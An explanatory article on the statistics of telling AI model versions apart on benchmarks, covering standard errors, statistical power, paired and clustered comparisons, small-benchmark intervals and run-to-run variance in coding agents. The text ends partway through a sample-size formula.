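# Can the difference between one AI model version and the next be measured?

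## What it takes to detect a change between two versions

Companies that build large language models release a new version every few weeks or months. Here, "version" means a model, or a software agent built on one, as it was when released or tested. Most releases come with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and readers treat a change in score as a change in the model. But every score has some chance error, which is often larger than the gain from one version to the next. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report that accompanied the model's release in September 2026, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at 160.73 on its index of general capability, with a 95% range of 157.35 to 167.11, and the slightly older Claude Mythos 5 at 159.46, with a range of 156.30 to 165.46. The ranges mostly overlap, so these figures don't establish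 which of the two is more capable. Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, scores 130 on the same index, about 30 points lower, and a difference that large is clear without a statistical test.

So a series of version changes, each too small to detect, can add up to an obvious difference. The arithmetic is short but requires a few terms.

### The error in a score

On a benchmark of questions graded right or wrong, a model's score is the share it gets right. That score could have been different for two reasons.

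One source of uncertainty is question-sampling noise, which arises because a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an unlimited, unseen pool and seeks to estimate the average score over the whole pool. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a simple example with 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Each model always gives the same answer when asked the same question again. B's lead of two still means very little, because a different draw of 100 questions would typically change A's count by about five.

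The other is run-to-run variance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 conference review, adds hardware and environmental randomness to the causes. The two kinds of noise add up as variances (a variance is the average squared deviation from the mean):

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from repeated answers

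Miller works through a case in which question difficulty is spread evenly, from questions the model never gets right to questions it always gets right. A single answer then has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the questions and 1/6 from the answers. Averaging the results of many runs removes the 1/6, but only adding questions reduces the error from the remaining 1/12.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For n right-or-wrong questions and a share p answered correctly,

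SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model gets half of 100 questions right, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points. If its chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, repeating the questions can reduce this to 2.9 points at best. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but they often aren't. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a true standard error about three times what the formula gives.

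A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Over many valid uses of the method, 95% of such intervals contain the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out that 95% is not the probability that any particular interval contains the true value.

The z-score for a comparison of two versions is the difference between their scores divided by the standard error of that difference. If the true difference is zero, z falls more than 1.96 from zero only 5% of the time, and by convention a z that far from zero is called statistically significant. The P value is the chance of getting a z at least as far from zero as the one observed, if there were no true difference and every other assumption held. Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for this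 calculation. Greenland and colleagues give an example in which the intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, overlap even though the difference between the two estimates is significant (P = 0.03).

The power of a test is the probability, before anyone runs it, that the result will be significant if there is a true difference of a given size. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the minimum detectable effect as the same calculation in reverse. It starts with a chosen power, usually 80%, and solves for the size of the difference. At 80% power, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors of the difference. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach the significance threshold, and another 0.84 are needed so that chance puts the result below the threshold only one time in five.

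### Ten versions, one point apart

Suppose a company releases ten versions of a model, and their true scores on a benchmark rise 1 point at a time from 50 to 59. Each measured score has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is about what a model that gets half the questions right would have on a benchmark of 1,100 independent questions. That number of questions is fairly generous, since Wang notes that leading benchmarks for AI agents often have fewer than 1,000.

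Here δ is the gain per step (1 point), σ is the standard error of one score (1.5 points) and n is the number of versions (10). The calculation assumes that the gain is the same at every step and that the errors are independent, normally distributed and of known size.

**Neighbours.** When two errors are independent, their variances add, so the difference between two scores has variance σ² + σ² and standard error σ√2, or 2.12 points. The true difference is δ. On average, then,

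z = δ/(σ√2) = 1/2.12 ≈ 0.47

The measured z scatters around 0.47 with a standard deviation of 1, so the chance that it lands beyond 1.96 on either side, which is the test's power, is about 8%. A test that could detect nothing would still reach significance 5% of the time by luck, so this one is barely better than useless. In about a third of such comparisons, the newer version will score lower than the older one even though it is better. The rare significant results aren't much use either. The measured difference has to be at least 4.2 points to reach significance, so any step that passes the test looks at least four times as large as it really is, and about one in ten of the passing results shows the older version ahead.

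**First against last.** The true difference is now (n − 1)δ, or 9 points. The standard error is still σ√2, because there are still only two scores in the comparison:

z = (n − 1)δ/(σ√2) = 9/2.12 ≈ 4.2

Power is about 99%.

The total gain grows with each step, but over nine steps it carries no more error than over one. The total is the sum of the nine measured steps: version 2 minus version 1, plus version 3 minus version 2, and so on. Version 2's error is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does every other error except those of version 1 and version 10.

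The errors of the intermediate versions cancel only if the company uses the same score for each one in both of its comparisons. If it instead measured both versions again on a fresh test for every comparison, all eighteen errors would stay in the sum. The standard error of the total would be 2.12 × √9 ≈ 6.4 points and z would be only 1.4, so adding up separately measured steps is a much less sensitive way to detect a change than comparing the first and last versions directly.

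**A fitted line.** Comparing the ends throws away the eight scores in between. A straight line through all ten uses them. Number the versions x = 1, 2, …, n, and let x̄ be the middle of that range. The usual least-squares estimate of the slope weights each score by its version's distance from the middle:

slope = Σ(x − x̄)·score / Σ(x − x̄)²

Each score's error therefore enters multiplied by (x − x̄)/Σ(x − x̄)². Square those multipliers, multiply by σ² and add them up, and the variance of the slope comes out as σ²/Σ(x − x̄)². For ten versions the distances from the middle are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 on each side, and their squares sum to 82.5. The general formula for equally spaced points is n(n² − 1)/12, which follows from the variance that Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, used to work out when surveys of wild animals can reveal a change in numbers. So

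z = δ√(n(n² − 1)/12)/σ = 9.08/1.5 ≈ 6.1

With only two versions, the formula reduces to the one for neighbours, as it should. With more versions, its z quickly exceeds the z for neighbours. Going from ten versions to twenty roughly doubles the z for comparing the first version with the last, and nearly triples the z for the line.

How well these results hold up depends on which assumption fails. If σ isn't known in advance, the analyst has to estimate it from the scatter of the scores around the line, which raises the threshold for significance. Gerrodette (1991), in *Models for Power of Detecting Trends*, conceded to two critics that this always lowers power. With ten versions, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.31, which hardly matters when z is 6.1. With five versions, it rises to 3.18, and the power of the fitted line drops from 56% to about 30%.

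The independence assumption is more worrying. Versions tested on the same benchmark share its questions, so they also share some of their errors. An error common to the whole series is harmless, because an easy set of questions raises all ten scores and cancels out of every difference. (Paired comparisons, the subject of the next section, rely on this.) But an error common to only part of the series can look like a real change. If the company changes its testing software after version 5, and the new software gives every model higher scores, the scores will show an improvement that didn't happen, and none of the formulas above would detect the error.

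The assumption of steady gains matters least, because a comparison of the first version with the last depends only on the total gain. If all nine points arrived in a single release, that release would have a z of 4.2 against its predecessor, and comparing neighbouring versions would detect the change. Neighbouring versions in the invented series are hard to tell apart because each step is small relative to the error, but real steps vary in size.

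### Grains and heaps

Two versions can each be indistinguishable from a third on a test and still differ significantly from each other. With the error in the example, two scores have to differ by 4.2 points to be significantly different. Suppose versions A, B and C score 50, 53 and 56. The 3-point differences between A and B and between B and C are not significant, but the 6-point difference between A and C is.

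The top five systems on *PolyRoute* (2026), a 322-item benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, all score within 2.8 points of each other. The smallest gap that a comparison among them could reliably detect is 3.6 points, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank them. Across the whole leaderboard, though, 55 of the 78 pairs of systems differ significantly, even at the 1% level.

Philosophers have known of a similar pattern since the fourth century BC, when Eubulides is thought to have posed the puzzle of the heap, or sorites (from the Greek *soros*, "heap"). One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain surely can't turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating that step leads to the conclusion that a million grains are not a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument needs a series ordered along some dimension,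 neighbours that are "either indiscriminable or just slightly different", and a word that is true at one end and false at the other. Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Some blame the vagueness of words like "heap". Defenders of the epistemic view hold that a heap begins at some exact number of grains, but that we can't find out what the number is.

The argument about the ten versions has the same form but is much less puzzling. In the invented series, version 2 is better than version 1 by exactly 1 point, so the premise "if version k is no better than version 1, then neither is version k + 1" is false at the first step. The premise is tempting because no test of neighbouring versions will show that it is false. No vague word is involved, and the situation is closer to what the epistemic view describes, with a definite fact at every step and instruments too coarse to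 find it.

That is why it matters to distinguish an undetected change from no change. If one company's versions improved by 1 point each time and another's never improved, a comparison of neighbouring versions would come out "not significant" 92% of the time for the first company and 95% of the time for the second. That result would be almost no help in working out which company the versions came from. A comparison of version 1 with version 10 would come out "not significant" about 1% of the time for the first company and still 95% for the second, so the same result would then be strong evidence that the versions came from the second.

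Suppose the measured gain between two neighbouring versions equals the true gain of 1 point. The confidence interval then runs from about −3.2 to +5.2, which includes zero, a loss of 3 points and a gain of 5. Greenland and colleagues list "not significant, therefore no effect" and "not significant, therefore small" among the common misreadings of statistical tests. They also show that several studies can be significant when combined even if none is significant alone. Five independent studies with P = 0.10 each, for example, give a combined P of 0.01. Anyone who wants to claim that a new version is no different has to show, with an equivalence test, that the difference lies within a stated margin, which usually takes a lot more data.

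### What to compare a new version with

Testing a series of releases requires choosing a reference model. With a fixed baseline, many releases are compared with the same version, such as versions 2 to 10 with version 1. With a rolling baseline, each version is compared with the one before it. Here are the results of each choice in the invented series.

| New version | True gain over version 1 | Expected z against version 1 | Power, fixed baseline | Power, rolling baseline |
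|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 point | 0.5 | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 2 points | 0.9 | 16% | 8% |
| 4 | 3 points | 1.4 | 29% | 8% |
| 5 | 4 points | 1.9 | 47% | 8% |
| 6 | 5 points | 2.4 | 65% | 8% |
| 7 | 6 points | 2.8 | 81% | 8% |
| 8 | 7 points | 3.3 | 91% | 8% |
| 9 | 8 points | 3.8 | 96% | 8% |
| 10 | 9 points | 4.2 | 99% | 8% |

Under the rolling baseline, where each version is compared only with the one before it, the nine comparisons will produce fewer than one significant result on average. A company could truthfully report "no significant change from the previous version" nearly every time while the model gained 9 points. The same arithmetic applies to losses. If each version were 1 point worse than the last at refusing dangerous requests, for example, a rule based only on comparison with the previous version would probably approve most of them.

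Comparing each version with a fixed baseline detects the change, but late. Power first passes 80% at version 7, when the model has already moved 6 points. Late detection is a problem in other fields too. Gerrodette worked out how to monitor California's sea otters from the air, assuming a population that grows 5% a year. Counting every third year instead of every year would halve the number of surveys needed to detect the growth, but it would delay detection from the seventh year to the ninth, when the population would have grown by 55% instead of 41%.

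With a fixed baseline, version 1's error enters every comparison. If version 1 happened to score 1.5 points too low, all nine later versions would look 1.5 points too good. Testers can reduce this error by measuring version 1 much more thoroughly than the others, with more questions as well as more runs. If its score had no error at all, the minimum detectable gain would fall from 5.9 points to 4.2. Testing at every release also means making nine comparisons, so the overall risk of a false alarm is higher than 5% unless the tester sets a stricter threshold. Version 1 also has to remain available, and the test has to be hard enough that later versions can still improve on it. A benchmark on which the old model scored 50% may be close to useless once the new ones score 99%.

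## Comparing two models on the same questions

The ten-version example treated the errors in any two scores as independent. A paired comparison instead uses the errors that two models share when they answer the same questions. Miller illustrates this with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, tested on three real benchmarks: MATH, a test of mathematical reasoning; HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks; and MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems in many languages.

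| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference (points) | Standard error if scores were independent | Standard error, paired | 95% interval, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | 4.4 | 2.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 (also clustered) | −6.1 to +0.7 |

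(The opening table of Miller's paper has 87.7% for Dreadnought on HumanEval. That is a misprint, since the difference of −3.1 only works with 86.7%, the figure in a later table.)

Galleon leads on MATH, the only one of the three benchmarks where the interval for the difference between the models excludes zero. Dreadnought leads on the other two by slightly wider margins, so just counting wins would favor Dreadnought.

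To get the paired standard error, subtract Dreadnought's score from Galleon's on each question i. On right-or-wrong questions the result, dᵢ, is +1, 0 or −1. Then treat the n differences as a single list with mean d̄:

SE_paired = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

The same number follows from the two models' separate standard errors and the correlation r between their question-by-question scores:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

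With r = 0 this is the formula for independent scores. On MATH, r is 0.5 and each model has a standard error of 0.7 points, so pairing lowers the standard error of the difference from 1.0 to 0.7 and raises z from 2.5 to 3.6. On HumanEval it moves z from −0.7 to −1.5, which is still short of significance. (With the single-model errors and the correlation of 0.64 that Miller lists, the formula actually gives 2.6 points for HumanEval, not 2.1. The conclusion is the same either way.)

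Pairing helps on right-or-wrong questions because a question that both models get right, or both get wrong, gives no information about which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of claimed improvements in answering questions about videos, calculates the minimum detectable effect from how often two systems disagree. If they disagree on a share p of n questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(p/n), and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times that. On 1,000 questions, this is about 4 percentage points if the models disagree on 20% of the questions and about 2 points if they disagree on 5%. Successive versions of one model probably agree more than unrelated models do, which makes a given gap between them easier to detect.

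### Questions that come in groups

On MGSM the standard error went up. If all 2,500 questions were independent, z would be −2.1 without pairing, and Dreadnought's lead would be significant. Pairing alone would move z to about −2.7, making the lead look even stronger.

But MGSM doesn't contain 2,500 independent questions. It contains 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in French will often fail in German too. The clustered standard error allows for this. For every pair of questions i and j from the same group, it adds the product of their deviations from the average score s̄:

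SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products average out to roughly zero and the standard error stays about the same. If the answers in each group are always all correct or all wrong, the standard error is what it would be with only 250 questions. Comparing two models uses the same calculation, with the differences dᵢ in place of the scores. On MGSM, this brings z to −1.6.

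The size of the correction varies a lot. Using real results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the correction was only 10%.

Drawing several questions from the same source multiplies the variance of a score by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions from each source and ρ is the correlation between questions from the same source. Survey statisticians call this factor the "design effect". *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. When a small open model answered 100 problems, the typical error in its score was 2.7 points if the problems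 came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points if they came from only ten. The ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide with ten templates as with 100, so with ten they contained the model's score on the full pool of problems only 51% of the time. Going from five variants per template to ten lowers the error by only about 2%.

Some kinds of grouping add less error. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, draws on 12 code repositories, and Qiu found little correlation between tasks from the same repository. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories gave an error of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 random tasks. All these figures are for a single model's score. Grouping probably affects a paired difference less, because a template that is hard for one version is usually hard for the next.

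Miller thinks a careful analyst would tend to favor Galleon, contrary to the first impression that Dreadnought is better overall. The results don't fully support that conclusion, because the HumanEval interval still includes a 7-point lead for Dreadnought. Wang suggests combining benchmarks by adding their z-scores and dividing by the square root of the number of benchmarks, which here gives (3.6 − 1.5 − 1.6)/√3, or about 0.3. Weighting every question equally, instead of every benchmark, raises this to about 1.8, which is still not significant. Galleon is better at MATH, but these results don't show which model is better overall.

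### How many questions a comparison needs

A tester can work out in advance whether a benchmark is large enough. Miller's formula for the number of questions is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

where

- n is the number of independent questions;
- δ is the smallest true difference in average score that the tester wants to detect;
- α is the false-alarm rate the tester accepts when there is no difference, and z_α/2 is the matching threshold (1.96 for 5%);
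- β is the chance of missing a true difference of size δ, and z_β is 0.84 when β is 20%, which means 80% power;
- ω² is the variance, from one question to another, of the gap between the two models' expected scores. A model's expected score on a question, x, is the share of attempts it would get right if it could try for ever, and ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B);
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the run-to-run variances of a single answer from each model, averaged over the questions;
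- K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers that each model gives to each question.

The middle bracket divided by n is the squared standard error of the paired difference. At 80% power, the minimum detectable effect δ equals 2.8 standard errors. Squaring both sides of that equation and solving for n gives the formula.

Miller's first example has no run-to-run variance, because the tester reads off the probability that the model assigns to the right answer and doesn't sample an answer at all. To detect a difference of 3 points with ω² = 1/9,

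n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969

Miller concludes from this that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. But the example mistakenly derives an ω² of 1/9 from the assumptions that both models' expected scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Those assumptions give an ω² of 1/12, for which 727 questions would be enough. The figure of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third, which is no less plausible.

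Most benchmarks grade sampled answers, and this matters more. If each model's run-to-run variance is 1/6, as it is when success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, grading one answer per question raises the requirement from 969 questions to nearly 3,900. Because the requirement is inversely proportional to δ², detecting a one-point step like those in the ten-version series would take nine times as many, or about 35,000 questions, and very few benchmarks are close to that size.

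The other example uses a fixed benchmark of 198 questions and the same variances. Miller puts the minimum detectable effect at 13.2 points with one answer per question from each model and 7.5 points with ten. (For exactly 198 questions the formula gives 13.3 and 7.6.) Further repeats help little: even with a million answers per question, the minimum would be 6.6 points, because the formula doesn't divide ω², the variance from the choice of questions, by K. Repeats alone therefore can't make this benchmark detect a 3-point difference.

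If new questions are available, adding them is also a better use of a fixed number of answers than repeating old ones. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,900 questions with one answer each, or 1,260 questions with ten answers each, which is 12,600 answers from each model. Repeats make sense when questions are expensive to write and answers are cheap.

All of this depends on ω², whose value in these examples is illustrative. If one model were better than the other by the same amount on every question, ω² would be zero, and repeated answers could reduce the error without limit.

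### How much noise averaging can remove

Wang measured how large each kind of noise is in practice, calling question-sampling noise "data noise" and run-to-run variance "prediction noise". The study applies the paired calculation to every pair of models with similar scores on a benchmark, using millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. Separating the two kinds of noise requires several answers from each model to the same question. Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model for MATH500, a 500-question maths benchmark. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had only one answer per task from each model, so Wang could measure only the total noise on that benchmark.

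The total turned out to be very predictable. On a given benchmark, nearly all pairs of models with similar scores have about the same paired standard error, and it is close to the standard error of a single score:

SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n)

Without pairing, the standard error would be √2 times as large. A simple statistical model reproduces this. Suppose each question has its own probability u of being answered correctly, the same for both AI models, and most questions are either nearly always answered correctly or nearly always answered incorrectly (u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution). The difference between two independent answers then has variance 2u(1 − u), which averages p(1 − p) over the questions. In this statistical model ω² is zero, so all the noise in the comparison is run-to-run.

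When real models were compared on the same questions at the usual settings for randomness, the noise from rerunning them was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was usually less than half of that from variation between repeated answers, so averaging enough answers per question could cut the total standard error by more than half. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of models that score about 50%, with one answer per question, needs a measured difference of about 12 points to reach statistical significance. Either pairing the results by question or averaging many answers per question lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

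Averaging helps even more when the models are closely related. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same saved model. Question-sampling noise was only about a sixth of run-to-run noise. With one answer per task, the paired z-score was 1.7. Averaging over five successive saved copies from each run raised it to 3.5.

In the ten-version series, pairing alone would lower the standard error of a one-point step from 2.1 points to about 1.5, which would raise power only from 8% to 10%. But if neighbouring versions were as similar as Wang's two training runs, 36 answers per question would lower the standard error to about 0.35 points and raise power to about 80%. That is close to a best case, and it would take nearly 40,000 answers from each version. Still, some small steps that go undetected could be detected with more answers.

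One exception is CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where the main source of noise depended on the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). Run-to-run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question-sampling noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Miller had warned against lowering the temperature because doing so can turn noise that averaging over runs would reduce into noise that remains. For example, a model that gets a question right 60% of the time may get it right every time at temperature zero, and one that gets it right 40% of the time may always fail. Pairing also does less on multiple-choice tests when models score close to chance. Wang's data all come from tasks with right and wrong answers, and the study doesn't correct for clustering.

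A difference that averaging makes statistically significant may also have little practical value. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of getting each of 100 true-or-false questions right, and model B has a 61% chance. With enough answers, B's score is significantly higher. But if each model answers every question many times and submits its most common answer, both get everything right.

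Testing many models at once brings back the problem of false alarms. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairwise tests was significant in 19% of the simulations. With six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for the number of tests, and 3 did afterward. Pairing lowered the standard error from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but 5 pairs were significant before correction with or without it.

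### When the benchmark is small

All these intervals rely on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent scores has a roughly normal, bell-shaped error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Position* that many of the benchmarks researchers now care about have too few questions for this. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, has 75 tasks, and one mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark has 15 questions. The failure is clearest when a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, because p(1 − p) is then zero, which makes the standard error zero and the "95% interval" run from 100% to 100%.

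To see how often such intervals go wrong, they simulated benchmarks with known accuracies. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. The usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller benchmarks. In separate simulations of clustered questions and of paired models, intervals also contained the true value too rarely, including the clustered and paired intervals that Miller recommends. The bootstrap, a popular method that estimates error by resampling the observed results, was no better.

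For a single score they recommend one of two replacements, the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval, from 1927, is centred on the score the model would have if it had got about two more questions right and two more wrong. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the results. After c right answers and w wrong ones, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + c, 1 + w) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. For the model with 20 out of 20, both methods give a much more sensible interval, from 84% to about 100%.

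When two models answer the same questions, the Bayesian method also has to estimate the correlation between them. It draws 10,000 possible combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, and weights each by how well it fits the observed results. For clustered questions, a Bayesian model that lets difficulty vary between groups was the only method tested that gave accurate results at every sample size.

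The main simulations favored the Bayesian intervals because the true accuracies came from the same distribution that those intervals assume. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. It is fairer to question how large the problem is. With 100 questions, the usual interval misses the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and Wang considers the errors with that many questions important only in the tails.

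Most of Miller's advice still holds. Bowyer and colleagues agree that results should have error bars, accept the usual ones for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and decline to give an exact cutoff. The problem doesn't affect the MATH result, which uses 5,000 questions, and wouldn't affect a benchmark that follows Miller's advice to have at least 1,000 independent questions. Testers should switch methods for existing benchmarks like HumanEval, where the sample-size formula is only a rough guide because it uses the same approximation. When questions are clustered, testers should look at the number of groups. Qiu's benchmark had 100 questions but only ten templates, and 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the right value only 85% of the time.

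The replacements give more accurate intervals, but they don't make a small benchmark more sensitive. The Wilson interval for a model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly still runs from about 40% to 60%.

### What low power does to significant results

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests that was then a standard way of comparing models. For each test, it estimated the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest improvement over the best existing model that the test could reliably detect, and compared it with the average improvement that papers had claimed. On SST-2, which has 1,821 test sentences, the minimum detectable effect was 1.0 points and the average claimed improvement was 0.6. On MRPC, with 1,725 items, the figures were 1.6 and 0.6. Larger tests did better. On QNLI,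 with 5,463 items, the figures were 0.55 and 1.3. Overall, the paper estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements came from comparisons with adequate statistical power.

Low power also makes the improvements that reach significance look too large, as in the ten-version series. Card and colleagues calculate this effect for a paired comparison in which a new model is truly 2 points better than the old one on a 500-question test. The two models agree on 90% of the questions, the new one alone is right on 6%, and the old one alone is right on 4%. This comparison has about 25% power. When the result is significant, the measured gain averages 1.9 times the true one, or nearly 4 points. With 2,000 questions, power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to 1.1 times.

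Results that reach statistical significance are mostly ones that chance has inflated. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. When errors are normally distributed, the ratio depends only on power. At 80% power it is 1.12, which hardly matters. Below 50% it becomes a serious problem, and below 10% a significant result also has a fair chance of having the wrong sign. At the 8% power of the ten-version series, the ratio is about five.

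Low statistical power is a problem in medical trials as well as AI benchmarks. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) found a median power of 0.13 across a large set of medical trials. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9.

These corrections require an estimate of the true effect. The measured gain may be too large, so Gelman and Carlin recommend an estimate from outside the study. For a new model version, the obvious candidate is the gains from earlier releases. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the exaggeration ratio is less useful than its supporters think, and that authors would do better to report the "critical effect size", the smallest measured difference that could have been significant. In the ten-version series, that is 4.2 points. A reader who knows this, and knows that versions usually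 improve by about a point, has reason to suspect that a significant gain of 5 points is exaggerated.

The same filter applies when a company tests a new version on twenty benchmarks and announces only the significant gains. Even if every announced gain is real, the average of those gains will be too high, and the overstatement is worse when the benchmarks are smaller. Running both versions on fresh questions from the same benchmarks removes the bias, provided the company publishes the results however they turn out.

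## Repeated runs of the same coding agent

A coding agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands, read the results and edit files. One attempt at a task can take hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so most researchers run an agent once per task and report the share of tasks it solved. Single runs are why Wang couldn't separate the two kinds of noise on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on all 500 tasks, which isolates the run-to-run variance.

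The researchers used three models with openly available weights. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further as a coding agent, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. Each model worked in two scaffolds. Nano-agent is a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote themselves so that no model could have trained on it. R2E-Gym has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it in training. The researchers ran each of the six pairings at the model's recommended temperature and again at temperature 0, for a total of 12 configurations, 120 runs and 60,000 trajectories (full records of individual attempts).

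The table gives the average share of tasks solved over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in parentheses.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
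| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. At its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent solved 28.8% of the tasks in one run and 32.4% in another. A developer who published the lower score first and the higher one later could have reported a 3.6-point gain without changing anything.

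The scores vary because agents solve many tasks only some of the time. In five attempts, DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 15.5% every time. It would therefore solve about 37% of the tasks in some attempts but not others. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the most successful pairing, that share is 27%.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't help

At temperature 0 a model always outputs the token with the highest probability, so in theory ten runs should be identical. In none of the six pairings did the standard deviation fall, and on average it rose from 1.2 points to 1.5. (With ten runs, each of these standard deviations is itself uncertain by about a quarter, so the rise may be chance.)

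The remaining randomness comes partly from rounding. Computers round the result of each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware, how the work is split among processors, and which other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost tied for the highest probability, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs.

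Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the performance that the tester wanted to measure. DeepSWE-preview's score dropped by 11 points on nano-agent and 15 on R2E-Gym, so a tester who chose temperature 0 to get a repeatable score would be measuring a much worse agent without making the score any more repeatable.

### From one token to a different patch

In one task, the agent must make a small addition to Django, a Python web framework, so that programs can loop directly over a "Paginator" object. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on nano-agent at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code.

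A language model computes each token's probabilities from all the text before it, so from token 94 on, the two runs had different inputs, and their probabilities differed by much more than a rounding error. The runs then issued different commands. One searched a single file, whose path the model had guessed correctly, and the other searched the whole directory. The commands returned different output, which the scaffold added to the model's input, so the inputs differed even more. The first run failed because it put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second run put the method in the right place and passed.

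The example shows that nothing makes two runs converge again once they differ. It would be too strong to say that the wording at token 94 caused the failure, because both runs located the right file and the failing run could have recovered at many later points.

Repeated runs nearly always diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median pair of runs diverged at token 5 at the recommended temperature, about 0.5% of the way through, and at token 56 at temperature 0. The 51-token delay hardly matters in such a long trajectory. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the variance further, but they did not test this. The variation in scores is limited, though, because each attempt either passes or fails. On 500 independent tasks, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed about 2.2 points.

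### How many runs a comparison needs

To detect a true difference of Δ between two agents with 80% power, each agent needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

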